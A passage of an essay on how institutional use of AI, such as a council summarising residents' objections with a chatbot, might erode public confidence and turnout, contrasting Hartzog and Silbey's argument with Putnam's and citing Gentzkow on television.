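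Only the last part of their argument, about isolation, overlaps with the worry about companion chatbots. The rest concerns what happens inside an institution that adopts AI. A council might, for example, use a chatbot to summarise residents' objections to a new road. The residents would still know each other and write in, but the councillors would stop reading the letters, and nobody could explain why one objection never reached them. Residents might reasonably conclude that writing in is pointless. They would then withdraw because they had lost confidence in the council, whereas in Putnam's account people withdraw first and the council suffers later.

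The two arguments need different evidence. Researchers could test Hartzog and Silbey's by comparing courts, newspapers or councils that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, looking at how good their decisions are and how far the public accepts them. They would learn little about this argument from club membership, whether it held steady or fell.

AI might also lower turnout by drawing people away from political news, as Gentzkow found television did in the United States. If people ask a chatbot for the news and stop paying for a local paper, the paper may close, and even residents who have never used a chatbot would know less about their council. Having more friends would not protect them from this.
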